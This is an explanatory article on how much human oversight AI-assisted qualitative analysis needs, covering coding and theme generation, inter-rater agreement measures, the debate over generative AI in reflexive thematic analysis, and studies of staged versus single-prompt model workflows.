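# Human Oversight and Full Automation in AI-Assisted Qualitative Research Synthesis

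## How many answers become a few themes

Qualitative research synthesis condenses a large body of what people have said or written into a short account of its main patterns. Social scientists do it with interview transcripts, government departments with responses to public consultations, and companies with free-text answers to customer surveys. Each transcript, response or answer is an input, and a project may have a dozen or many thousands.

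Until recently, somebody had to read every answer. Since the release of GPT-3.5 in November 2022, researchers have given more and more of this work to large language models, programs that produce text in reply to a written instruction (a prompt). *Position* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 such studies, most of which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It puts the time needed to produce a first set of labels and themes from interview transcripts at under ten minutes, compared with five to eight hours for human analysts. The time is saved because people read less, so the quality of the result depends on what they still read and on the instructions and automatic checks that replace the rest of their reading.

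### Twelve answers to one question

Suppose a bus company asks local residents, "What would make you use the bus more often?" Here are twelve invented answers and how an analyst might interpret them.

| | Answer | Codes | Theme on the longlist | Published theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "If it came when the timetable says." | late running | Reliability | A more dependable service |
| 2 | "Cheaper. £3 each way adds up." | fare too high | Cost | Lower fares |
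| 3 | "Last bus is 6.40 and I finish work at 7." | no evening bus | Hours of service | A more dependable service |
| 4 | "Nothing, I like driving." | prefers car | No change wanted | none |
| 5 | "Always late, and the app is wrong too." | late running; wrong live times | Reliability | A more dependable service |
| 6 | "A Sunday bus, so I can get to church." | no Sunday bus | Hours of service | A more dependable service |
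| 7 | "Driver pulled off before I sat down. I fell." | unsafe driving | Access and safety | none |
| 8 | "Price, and something after 8pm." | fare too high; no evening bus | Cost; Hours of service | Lower fares; A more dependable service |
| 9 | "I would if the wheelchair ramp worked. Twice it didn't." | ramp broken | Access and safety | none |
| 10 | "It's fine as it is." | content | No change wanted | none |
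| 11 | "Fares are OK. It's 40 minutes in the rain with no shelter." | long wait; no shelter | Reliability | A more dependable service |
| 12 | "A return costs more than parking." | fare too high | Cost | Lower fares |

A code is a short label that an analyst attaches to a passage to say what it is about. Coding is the first step, and it already loses some detail. The code "No evening bus" covers answers 3 and 8, but it leaves out the one detail in answer 3 that a timetable planner could act on, which is that the last bus leaves twenty minutes before this person finishes work. Answer 11 opens with the remark that fares are OK, which the analyst left uncoded because they were collecting things people want changed.

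Next, the analyst groups the codes into themes. A theme is a broader pattern that covers several codes and that the analyst reports as a finding. The first grouping produces a longlist, which here contains five candidate themes before the final merging step. The analyst drops "No shelter" because it fits none of them and was mentioned only once. "No change wanted" groups a contented passenger with a committed driver, whose only similarity is that neither asked for anything.

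The company wants fewer than five themes on a slide, so the analyst combines Reliability and Hours of service into "A more dependable service", renames Cost "Lower fares" and leaves out the rest. "A more dependable service" doesn't quite fit answer 6, because that person complained that there is no Sunday bus at all.

Once the themes are named, the analyst goes back through the answers, assigns each to zero, one or more themes, and counts the answers under each theme. Six of the twelve answers fall under dependable service and three under fares, with answer 8 in both. These counts record only whether a theme is present in an answer. They do not show that answer 11 disputes the complaint about fares, or that a fall on a moving bus might matter more than a £3 ticket.

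The published sentence might read, "Half of respondents want a more dependable service, and a quarter want lower fares." Both numbers are correct and nobody made a mistake, but the sentence leaves out the wheelchair user and the passenger who fell. Another analyst could have kept the theme "Access and safety" and led with it, using the same twelve answers. Beth Simone Noveck, who develops courses for public servants on consulting the public, writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears.

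Theme generation proposes a list of themes from the inputs, and theme mapping assigns each input to those themes. The two steps go wrong in different ways. If theme generation misses the broken ramp, no later count can include it, however many people reported it. Misplacing one answer during theme mapping puts a count off by one, though a model that misreads the same phrase every time will cause a much larger error.

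### Where the codes come from

The bus analyst worked inductively, drawing the codes from the answers. In deductive analysis, the analyst starts with a set of codes and applies them to the material. Ortloff, Fassl and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *Different Researchers, Different Results?* and call the set of codes a codebook. *Developing research questions in conversation with the literature* cites the methodologist Boyatzis's advice that each codebook entry should include a label, a definition and a description of when to use it.

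If the bus company had started with a codebook of punctuality, price, frequency and cleanliness, the ramp would not have fitted any of the codes. But the company would have learned that nobody mentioned cleanliness. An inductive analysis would probably not have shown that, because it would never have created the code. In *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI*, one pair of people worked inductively and another deductively on text messages from the same study. The members of the inductive pair each built a codebook from the messages and then agreed on a joint one. The deductive pair started from a list of codes based on theories of behaviour change, such as the health belief model.

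Of the 56 studies that Yi and colleagues reviewed, 36 (64%) were inductive and 9% were purely deductive. Large projects often need both approaches, first to generate themes inductively and then to map answers to those themes, which serve as the codebook. Reflexive thematic analysis, the method of the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, has no fixed codebook because the researcher's own interpretation is the means of analysis.

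### Who reads what

A model can take over any of these steps, and people can follow its work closely or not at all. *Not a Collaborator or a Supervisor, but an Assistant* (Puranik, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses Lubars and Tan's scale of delegation, which has four levels: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with a person's help, and full automation. The study left full automation out of its interviews with 16 qualitative researchers because earlier work had met such strong resistance to it. The scale sorts arrangements by who leads, but when there are thousands of inputs it is more useful to sort them by what a person reads, which gives a slightly different set of four.

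In the first approach, people do the analysis with a model's help. A person reads every input, and the model suggests codes or points to passages the person may have missed. This keeps the most human judgement but saves the least time.

In the second group, people approve each stage before the next one starts. In *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI systems that software developers want, models proposed themes, and the researchers then validated and refined the codebook. Three models (a GPT, a Gemini and a Claude Opus) coded every response against the approved codebook, and a theme counted when at least two of them assigned it. Consult, a UK government tool for consultation responses, also belongs in this group.

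In the third, the model runs from start to finish and people audit a sample of its output. This is attractive because the amount of reading no longer grows with the number of inputs. But the audit can miss rare complaints. If one respondent in 1,000 mentions a problem, a random sample of 200 answers will probably not include it.

The fourth is full automation. No person checks or changes anything between the raw inputs and the finished themes, though someone still chooses the model and writes the prompt.

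Three kinds of control can change the output in these arrangements. Human validation means that a person checks model output against the inputs and can change it. Checking against the inputs is essential because "A more dependable service" would seem plausible to someone who read only the theme titles. A prompt constraint is an instruction or required output format that limits what the model may produce. For example, the bus company could tell a model to keep any report of an injury as a separate theme, however few answers mention one. That would have preserved answer 7, but only because somebody thought of injuries beforehand, and it would not have preserved the mention of the ramp.

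Editorial selection is the choice of which themes, quotations and numbers to publish, and in what words and order. A person may well do this even when the earlier analysis was fully automatic, but they can choose only from the material they receive. An editor who receives the longlist can restore the theme "Access and safety", while one who receives only the two merged themes has no reason to suspect that it existed.

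### Scoring a model against a person

Researchers usually test theme mapping, or any other application of a codebook, by comparing the model's labels with a person's. Say a person reads 1,000 passages and finds a certain code in 80 of them. The model flags 60 passages, and 30 of those are among the person's 80.

| | Model flags it | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds the code | 30 | 50 | 80 |
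| Person does not | 30 | 890 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Percentage agreement is the share of passages on which the two made the same decision:

$$p_o = \frac{30 + 890}{1000} = 0.92$$

That score is less impressive than it sounds. A model that flags nothing would also agree with the person on 92% of passages, since the person did not apply the code to 920 of them.

The usual remedy is Cohen's kappa. The statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out, as McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, recounts, that raters who are merely guessing will sometimes agree. Kappa therefore subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, $p_e$, given how often each rater uses the code. Here the person uses it 8% of the time and the model 6%:

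$$p_e = (0.08 \times 0.06) + (0.92 \times 0.94) \approx 0.87$$

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx 0.39$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The model that flags nothing would score 0. For values in between, many researchers use labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: "fair" from 0.21, "moderate" from 0.41, and "substantial" from 0.61. They offered no evidence for those cut-offs.

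Three further measures treat the person's labels as the right answers. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, recall is the share of the person's passages that the model found, and F1 combines the two:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{60} = 0.50 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{30}{80} = 0.375$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.43$$

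So a model with 92% agreement missed 50 of the 80 passages. The published count would be 60 instead of 80, which hides how inaccurate the labels are, because the 30 wrong flags partly offset the 50 misses. Anyone who pulled quotations from those 60 passages would find that the person had judged half of them to be about something else.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 score 60 interview transcripts with mathematics teachers on four themes, from 0 (no evidence) to 2 (explicit evidence), and compared the scores with the consensus of two experts. On one theme, agreement was 0.93 and kappa was 0.20. When they ran the model ten times and took the majority score, agreement rose to 0.97 and kappa to 0.49. The increase in agreement amounts to about two of the 60 scores. Kappa can jump like this when nearly every case falls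 in the same category. *Psychological Dimensions of AI Implementation in Taekwondo* advises relying on percentage agreement for codes that only one or two participants mention, but neither measure is safe to use alone.

Averaging over themes can also make a model look better than it is. With the best single-run prompt that Tang and colleagues tried, GPT-4.1 matched the experts on 80% of scores but got all four themes right for only 47% of transcripts.

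### When competent people disagree

All of these measures use a person's reading as the standard, and another person might have read the passages differently. Ortloff and colleagues had 65 students and seven researchers code material about online security, mostly in pairs. The median kappa between partners was 0.70 on short survey answers and 0.41 on interviews, where pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.66. Inexperience does not seem to explain the low interview figure, since the researchers scored within the students' range. A model that reached 0.41 against one person on interviews would look mediocre on the Landis and Koch scale, even though it would be doing about as well as a typical human partner.

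Researchers disagree about how much this should worry anyone. Lakens (2026), in *On the reliability and reproducibility of qualitative research*, thinks most disagreement between coders can be fixed. He cites an interview study in which coders with a detailed codebook agreed 54% of the time on average, and 96% after they discussed their differences. On this view, disagreement is mostly a sign of vague codes or unclear instructions. Halpin, in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, is warier of consensus because power dynamics within a team and pressure to conform can shape it. The 96% agreement after discussion could reflect both clearer coding and social pressure, and the figure alone is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

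Lakens has a strong case about theme mapping, where a sharper definition often settles the matter. Theme generation is harder. In 1997, Armstrong and colleagues asked six researchers to identify the themes in one focus-group transcript. The six agreed closely on the basic themes but "packaged" them differently. In the bus survey, packaging decided whether readers learned about the broken ramp, though Lakens regards it as largely a matter of detail that better instructions could standardise. Yi and colleagues run into the same difficulty when they compare model themes with human ones. One model theme may correspond to several human themes, some human themes have no counterpart, and the field has no accepted gold standard for scoring the result.

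If a second competent reader reviewed the 30 passages that the model flagged and the person did not, and decided that 10 do express the code, precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 and F1 from 0.43 to 0.53 with no change in the model's output. Running the model again or adding a second model does not remove this dependence on human judgement. As Tang and colleagues point out, repeated agreement is evidence that a decision is stable, not that it is correct, and their own benchmark reflects one rubric and the judgement of the experts who applied it. A study that reports how well a model agrees with a person is much easier to interpret if it also reports how well two people agreed on the same material.

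## Deciding how much of the analysis to automate

How closely a model has to match a person and how much of its work a person should check depend on what the analysis is for. The bus company might want to know how many residents complain about late buses, hear about obstacles that nobody at the company has thought of, or understand what the lack of a Sunday bus means to someone who can't get to church.

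Counting known concerns is the easiest task to automate, because a person can check a sample and estimate how far off the counts are. Searching for unknown concerns is riskier, because nothing in the results shows that a theme was missed. Interpretation is harder still to automate, because it produces an argument about what people meant, and someone has to be able to defend that argument.

Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen (2026), in *To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?*, tie the decision to an older distinction between "small-q" and "Big Q" research. Small-q researchers borrow their standards from quantitative work. They want results another team could replicate, and they treat their own influence on the analysis as bias. Big Q researchers treat their subjectivity as a resource and look for what is surprising. Karhu and colleagues think language models suit small-q work, and that a team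 could even automate it fully if several models agreed closely enough. They advise nearly everyone against using models for Big Q analysis.

The suggestion about leaving people out seems too permissive, because models that agree may share a mistake. The distinction also fits the search for unknown concerns poorly. A company can take a small-q approach to that search, with no interest in anyone's subjectivity, but Karhu and colleagues warn that small-q researchers may discard a surprising response as an outlier. The broken wheelchair ramp in the bus survey was that kind of response.

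### The case against any generative AI in reflexive analysis

The strongest opposition to automation comes from researchers who practise reflexive thematic analysis. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) used this method to study how software engineering students rely on AI. The researchers' memos already contained the idea that students felt "gaslighted" by tools that suggested changes to everything, and this idea became part of the final themes. The first author grouped the codes into seven candidate themes, which the team later reduced to two. A different researcher might have read the same remarks as ordinary complaints about software. That possibility is not a defect in reflexive analysis, as long as the researchers examine how they arrived at their own reading.

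The team used no generative AI for coding or building themes. It cited Braun and Clarke's own position and earlier findings that models are poor at latent interpretation (reading what people imply but do not state) and produce overlapping themes.

Braun and Clarke set out that position with three co-authors and several hundred other signatories. In *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025), 419 researchers from 32 countries argue that approaches such as reflexive thematic analysis require "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher". Using generative AI in them is therefore "not methodologically congruent", meaning that the tool does not fit the assumptions of the method. With the passages that De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, quotes from the letter, the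 main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reflexive analysis consists of making meaning, and the researcher does this from a particular position, which they examine as they go.
2. A generative model predicts text from statistical patterns and understands neither the world nor the language.
3. So a model cannot do reflexive analysis.
4. Every phase, including initial coding, is part of that analysis.
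5. So researchers should not use a model in any phase.

Premises 1 and 4 describe the method, so no improvement in models would affect them. No test result could overturn premise 2 as the signatories worded it, because a model that produced excellent themes would still have produced them by prediction. A weaker version of premise 2, that models miss what people imply, can be tested, but a study of older models cannot settle it for current ones.

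The move to step 5 needs another premise, because researchers already use tools that cannot make meaning while coding, such as a word processor's search function. The missing premise is probably that researchers get to know the material by coding it, and get to know it less well if they start from a model's codes. Karhu and colleagues likewise doubt that reading AI output brings the same understanding as working directly with participants and data. This claim about how people learn is plausible, and a better model would not refute it. A better model might make the problem worse by giving researchers fewer reasons to go back to the transcripts.

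The signatories also argue that qualitative research should remain a "distinctly human practice", which people carry out with or about other people. This is a value judgement, and it would rule out even a flawless model. Their last argument concerns harm to the environment and to exploited workers in the Global South. It depends on how companies build and run their models, so cleaner electricity or better pay would weaken it, but higher accuracy would not. In a passage quoted in *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026), the signatories describe this argument as more ethical than methodological but "interconnected" with the other two. It would seem to apply equally to a model used only to count complaints about late buses.

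Most of the case does not depend on what models can do, so a team that accepts it has no reason to wait for a better model. It is less clear how much research the case covers. The letter's title and abstract limit the rejection to reflexive approaches, but De Paoli reads it more broadly because the remark about a distinctly human practice refers to qualitative research in general. Even so, a department that uses a fixed codebook to count objections neither does reflexive analysis nor claims to.

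Couto Teixeira, Tschopp and Jobin (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Research Methods*, reject generative AI for all qualitative inquiry because of commercial opacity, poor documentation and models' tendency to produce incorrect output. Unlike the signatories' main premises, these objections depend on the system. A team can choose a model with published training data and measure its errors on the team's own material.

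### Judging the result or the process

De Paoli's reply follows the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a machine's answers could pass for a person's. De Paoli likewise sets aside whether a machine can "really" perform qualitative analysis and asks whether an artificial system can produce results close enough to a human analyst's. The system includes the person who writes the prompts, divides up the material and revises the procedure when the output is poor.

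De Paoli then works through Turing's list of objections. To the objection that models lack understanding, De Paoli replies that we can't inspect understanding in other people either, so we judge them by what they do. De Paoli finds that the claim that only a human could do the work rests mostly on intuition. Critics offer one experiment as evidence, in which Microsoft's Copilot failed at thematic analysis, but De Paoli considers it badly designed, and a rerun on one of its datasets with GPT-4o went much better. De Paoli answers the objection that models are opaque by pointing out that passengers trust aeroplanes without understanding how they work.

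The aeroplane comparison is weak because regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas nobody has certified a particular prompt for a particular set of interviews. Trust has to come from checks on that material. The reply to the argument from understanding is better, but it only works for people who want the result. If a bus company needs a list of complaints, it makes sense to compare the model's list with a person's. But when the point of the analysis is the researcher's own engagement with the material, a similar list does not show that this happened. De Paoli comes close to conceding this, writing that the opposing philosophical positions can hardly be reconciled. De Paoli also does not expect the system to have done better than the original human analysts.

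Others reply with figures. Goh (2026), in *Qualitative researchers' AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*, cites a study of 371 transcripts of classroom discussions in which an AI system, which Goh does not name, reached 96% agreement with expert analysts on students' reasoning. Goh runs a company that sells AI tools for qualitative research, and percentage agreement does not correct for agreement by chance. The figure is also the wrong kind of evidence for reflexive research, because reflexive researchers do not regard agreement between coders as a sign of quality. Karhu and colleagues give this mismatch as an example of applying small-q standards to Big Q work.

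A disagreement in the same study provides a better argument. The system classed a student's personal anecdote, which the human analysts had dismissed, as evidence for a claim, and the researchers had to reconsider what they counted as reasoning. Goh concludes that a model can provoke reflexivity in a researcher without being reflexive itself. This challenges the inference that researchers should not use a model because it cannot do the analysis. But the exchange was useful because the analysts had already formed a view that the model could contradict, so it supports only a modest kind of automation.

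### Human-led and human in the loop

Several replies to the letter take roughly that position. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning-making, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify a categorical ban. She would rather distinguish AI-led analysis from human-led practice. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, defend AI as analytic support within reflexive research, provided the researcher keeps close control. They compare AI with the software qualitative researchers already use to organise their codes.

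*Ask, 'Who Is Doing the Thinking'?* (Buckland, 2026), by a user research consultant, gives the clearest account of human-led analysis in practice. Buckland objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it makes the person a checkpoint in a process that the model runs. In a human-led analysis, the researcher takes notes during the interviews, compares them with any observers' notes, rereads the transcripts, and writes down themes and doubts before opening an AI tool. The researcher then gives the model bounded tasks, such as finding quotations for a theme, looking for evidence against it, or pointing out details the researcher has overlooked.

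The same model might produce much the same themes whether a person reads them before or after writing their own, but the order changes what the person does with them. A person who has already written their own themes can test one analysis against the other instead of just reviewing the model's.

Buckland also points out that a transcript leaves out much of an interview, such as a hesitation before a difficult answer or a question that the interviewer decided not to ask. The researcher should therefore lead the interpretation when someone who was not there could not fully grasp the material from the transcript alone. Short survey answers are easier to understand on their own, because no interviewer was present and the question supplies most of the context. Buckland considers it low-risk to have a model group such answers. That is reasonable as far as interpretation goes, but missing a short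 answer such as "I fell" could still be serious.

Human-led analysis is the arrangement, among the four, in which people do the analysis with a model's help. "Human in the loop" could describe a person who approves every stage or one who glances at a few outputs at the end, so promising it commits a team to very little. A human-led analysis would not satisfy the signatories, who exclude AI from every phase. It does address the concern that researchers who delegate coding never get to know the material, but not the objections about human practice and harm.

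### Four ways of reading 63 United Nations texts

Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle compared the options on the same material, which debates about principle rarely do. They used 63 English-language United Nations documents about artificial intelligence from 2017 to 2024. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) gives the results.

| Workflow | Output | Who settled the themes |
|---|---|---|
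| Five experts working by hand | The standard of depth for the other three | The experts |
| A topic model, which finds clusters of words that occur together | 14 rough topics, with no quotations | The program, with a person left to interpret the clusters |
| A custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 codes, each with a quotation; 12 themes | The researchers, working from the codes |
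| A script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations; 57 overlapping themes, cut to 9 | Two merging passes under the researchers' criteria, which the researchers then checked |

All four workflows found the same broad subjects, including human rights, ethics and security. The experts also caught implicit relationships and unstated assumptions in the texts that the models missed. Because the expert reading was the standard for depth, the test could show what the models missed more easily than what the experts missed.

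Turobov and Coyle think the custom GPT-4 struck the best balance between depth and scope. They and Harding had described its protocol in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024). The experts spent their time on interpretation instead of extraction. The output was easy to check because every code had to carry a quotation. For instance, the model attached "UN's Role in AI Governance" to a sentence offering the United Nations as "a universal platform for discussion". But the model followed instructions inconsistently, sometimes produced spurious output and could not take in very long documents, so the researchers had to validate its work throughout. The limit on document length is a weakness of a 2024 model.

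The script automated only part of the analysis. It analysed every document separately, so it produced 57 overlapping themes, far too many to publish. The researchers wrote the criteria for merging them and checked the remaining nine against the codes and quotations. Leam reports that they regard this as authorship, because whoever writes the criteria decides which themes exist. In the bus survey, a criterion such as "merge any theme with fewer than three answers into a larger one" would have removed "Access and safety", even though it looks like a technical setting.

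This is the main reason Turobov and Coyle found no technical criterion for choosing a workflow. The workflows trade speed and cost against depth and control, and using a better model would not settle who writes the merging criteria, whose data rules apply or who is accountable for the themes in a briefing. Turobov and Coyle recommend the assisted workflow as the default, with a named official approving the choice.

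They are right that the decision cannot rest on accuracy alone, but technical results can still rule options out. The topic model supplied no quotations, so it is unsuitable for any finding that a reader might want to trace to its source. A model that missed half the relevant passages would be unfit for counting, no matter who approved it. The test covered one small set of formal, public documents, so it offers little guidance on angry survey answers or confidential interviews.

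### Stakes, confidentiality and volume

The stakes depend on what happens to people if the analysis is wrong and how easily the mistake can be corrected. A bus company that misjudges its weekly app feedback will probably receive the same complaints the next week, but if it withdraws a route because of a faulty summary, the passengers who relied on that route may not get another chance to object. High stakes justify spending more time on human checks, but it also matters what people check. They should check how answers were mapped to themes when a budget depends on a count, and the list of themes itself when a rare complaint might involve an injury.

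Confidentiality limits where the model can run more than it determines how much people must read. Both language-model workflows that Turobov and Coyle tested sent documents to a commercial provider. That did not matter for published United Nations texts, but an institution's data rules might forbid it for patient interviews, even with careful human review. One solution is to run a model in-house. De Paoli mentions a 2024 study by Mathis and colleagues that analysed sensitive data on a local machine using Llama, a model with downloadable weights. De Paoli also asked the UK Data Archive for permission before giving its interviews to GPT-4o, a sensible precaution with material that participants provided for another project.

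The usual argument for automation is volume, but it doesn't apply to every dataset. At two minutes each, one person can read 200 survey answers in less than seven hours, while 10,000 would take about 333 hours, or nearly nine working weeks. A team can read all 200 and use a model as a second reader. Reading all 10,000 is possible but slow, and without automation most of them may never be analysed. Goh makes this point about the 371 classroom transcripts, which would have occupied two research assistants for most of an academic year.

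*DeTAILS* (2025), which presents a tool for AI-supported reflexive analysis, extends the argument to sites such as Reddit, where the amount of text makes manual reflexive work nearly impossible. The argument is less convincing here because a reflexive researcher can choose a smaller set of posts to read closely, whereas a public body that has invited responses cannot limit its analysis to a selection of them.

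### The duty to consider consultation responses

In the UK, public bodies that consult have a legal duty to take the responses seriously. This duty is usually stated in terms taken from a 1985 High Court case about school closures, *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning*, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in 2014 in *R (Moseley) v Haringey London Borough Council*. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, and allow them adequate time. It must then conscientiously take the responses into account before it decides.

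This last requirement concerns the substance of what people wrote. It does not require a minister to read every response personally, and officials were summarising responses for ministers long before language models existed. It also does not specify who or what should do the first reading. But how often a point is made is a poor guide to its substance. Suppose 4,000 people object to a road scheme because of noise, and one resident points out that the traffic forecast omits a new hospital. The second objection would barely show up in a table of themes, though it might be the one that should change the decision.

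A department that relied on an unchecked summary would find it hard to show that it had considered the hospital. An audit of a random sample would probably miss it too. The department needs a way to get unusual responses to a person, such as having someone read every response that the model could not place under any theme. That would fail if the model filed the hospital under "traffic", so officials also need to check the large themes for points that only one or two people made.

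### Matching the arrangement to the purpose

Taken together, purpose and stakes suggest the following choices.

| Purpose | Stakes | Arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting known concerns | Low, such as weekly app feedback | Full automation | A few misplaced answers change no decision, and a persistent complaint will come up again. |
| Counting known concerns | High, such as published figures or a budget | The model runs from start to finish and people audit a sample | The codebook is settled, so the main risk is a wrong count, which a sample can reveal. |
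| Finding unknown concerns | Low | The model runs from start to finish and people audit a sample | Reading some raw answers gives people a chance to notice what the list lacks, and a missed concern costs little. |
| Finding unknown concerns | High, such as possible injury or exclusion | People approve each stage | Someone has to see the longlist before the final merge, because no later count can restore a lost theme. |
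| Answering a public consultation | High, with a legal duty to consider responses | People approve each stage and also read unusual responses | A point that one person made may matter more than a point that thousands made. |
| Interpreting what people meant | Any | People do the analysis with a model's help | The researcher has to defend the reading, so they should form it before they see the model's. |
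| Reflexive thematic analysis, for a team that accepts the signatories' case | Any | People do the analysis without a generative model | The main objections would stand even if the model made no mistakes. |

Fully automating low-stakes counts is the least secure choice, because a team may not know that the stakes are low until someone has read the answers. For example, weekly app feedback can contain a report of a fall. A company that automates the count should at least give passengers a separate way to report injuries directly to a person.

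A single project can also use more than one row. The bus company could have an analyst approve the longlist, use a model to map 10,000 answers to it, and audit a sample of the counts. If it then wanted to know what a Sunday bus would mean to the people who asked for one, it could interview a few of them and leave the model out.

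## Constraining the model with prompts and stages

Every arrangement that uses a model requires someone to instruct it. The wording of the instructions, the amount of text supplied with them, and the number of steps between answers and themes all affect what a reviewer receives.

### Three stages at three temperatures

A staged pipeline divides the analysis into separate tasks, each with its own prompt. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, used one on interviews with 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in a US hospital network. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes each and concerned the use of AI in health care. Gemini 2.5 Pro analysed the transcripts in three stages:

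1. **Open coding.** The model received one response at a time and labelled each distinct point, argument, condition or emotion. This produced 1,242 codes, about 62 per interview.
2. **Merging.** The model received all the codes and combined similar ones into a codebook of 16.
3. **Theme generation.** The model grouped the 16 codes into themes. The researchers ran this stage several times to see alternative groupings, then settled on four themes.

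The researchers set the temperature to 0.2 for coding, 0.3 for merging and 0.6 for theme generation. Temperature controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of each token (a word or part of a word). If a token has probability $p_i$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a code could begin with any of three words, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The most likely word's probability rises to 0.97 at a temperature of 0.2, 0.91 at 0.3 and 0.73 at 0.6. A low temperature suits coding because the same remark from two people should get the same label. A higher temperature makes sense for theme generation if somebody will compare the alternatives. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical output from a commercial model, because the hardware can round calculations slightly differently each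 time. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) therefore advises researchers to archive every output with its prompt and settings.

Most of the compression happened during merging, when an average of 78 codes went into each of the 16. A rare concern like the broken wheelchair ramp would be most likely to disappear at this stage. The research team reviewed the output of every stage, so it could still look for such a concern among the 1,242 original codes. Stein and colleagues describe these reviews as discussion towards a consensus, which leaves open how much the reviews changed.

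Three team members later applied the 16 codes to three transcripts without seeing the model's labels. Kappa averaged 0.34 between a person and the model and 0.38 between two people. The model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but both figures are low and the sample was small. Both the team members and the model used the codebook from the merging stage, so the comparison could not reveal concerns that merging had removed.

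### One prompt for the whole analysis

Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested the opposite approach by giving Microsoft's Copilot a single prompt for the whole analysis. In September 2024 they uploaded five health-related datasets that human researchers had already analysed and published. The prompt told Copilot to get to know the data, code it, develop and refine themes, and write a report of no more than 800 words with four to eight themes, the number of participants behind each, and supporting quotations. The team ran the prompt three times on each dataset and appraised the first output, searching the data for every quotation.

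Copilot finished in one to two minutes. On average, 36% of the quotations in a report were correct, 6.5% had altered wording, and 57.5% were fabricated, meaning that the researchers could find nothing similar in the data. These averages imply 58 quotations, 33 of them fabricated. One dataset supplied 14 of the 22 correct quotations and had no fabrications. Across the other four datasets, three quarters of the quotations were fabricated.

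Copilot also drew most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some datasets were more than 150 pages long. It never gave the number of participants behind a theme. The published human analyses had problems too. About 15% of their quotations could not be traced, partly because one team had deposited only 15 of its 54 interviews. *Correction* (Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues, 2025) later replaced the supplementary tables and one supplementary figure, but not the main table that gives these averages.

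De Paoli considers this experiment badly designed because the researchers gave Copilot too much text and too many tasks at once, then judged its first attempt without revising the procedure. The rerun with GPT-4o used data from 12 parents with traits of borderline personality disorder and 21 practitioners who support such parents. GPT-4o coded one interview at a time and attached a quotation to each code. It then merged duplicate codes and generated themes in response to separate prompts.

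Copilot had found eight themes in this dataset, all about parents, and had fabricated seven of its eight quotations. GPT-4o produced eight themes for the parents and six for the practitioners. De Paoli checked 21 of GPT-4o's 273 quotations and traced all 21 to the data, although the model had shortened four.

This does not show that the prompt rather than the model was at fault, because both changed, as did the amount of text and the number of stages. De Paoli also separated the parents' material from the practitioners' before generating those themes, and a model given only practitioners' interviews will almost inevitably produce themes from practitioners. Finding no fabrications in a sample of 21 quotations is compatible with a true fabrication rate of up to about 13%, which would still be far below Copilot's.

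GPT-4o did not follow all the staged instructions either. It was told to assign every code to a theme but left out four of the practitioners' 49 codes. De Paoli requested 14 sub-themes and got 16, one of which then appeared under two themes despite an instruction against duplicates. Dividing the material also affected the findings. GPT-4o produced no counterpart to the original researchers' theme about the impact of trauma when it analysed the two groups separately, but it did when it analysed them together.

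Another Copilot study partly supports the reply. Dhanoa, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Analysis of Qualitative Data*, put 23 interview transcripts into one file and tried different prompting methods. Copilot missed instructions in long prompts and did better with a series of short ones, but the same prompt and data still produced inconsistent counts and participant numbers.

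De Paoli is right that one overloaded prompt is a poor test of what language models can do. Jowsey and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of prompting might have produced more accurate output and that their results may not apply to other models. Measuring how much the workflow contributes requires an experiment that varies the workflow but keeps the model the same.

### Changing the workflow but not the model

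Meyer, Baker and Keefe (2025) ran this kind of experiment in *Enhancing Thematic Analysis With Local Large Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that can run on an organisation's own computers. They analysed feedback from 44 users of a software prototype, and four specialists rated the themes on a scale from 1 to 5.

A simple prompt that included all the feedback scored 4.1. Dividing the feedback into batches, with no other change, reduced the score to 1.14. The batched score rose to 3.9 when the researchers gave the model a role, had it reason step by step and told it to choose the most consistent of several answers. Another version, in which the model read one comment at a time and kept running notes, also scored 3.9. More stages are not always better, since for material this short, batching created a problem that took more elaborate prompts to fix.

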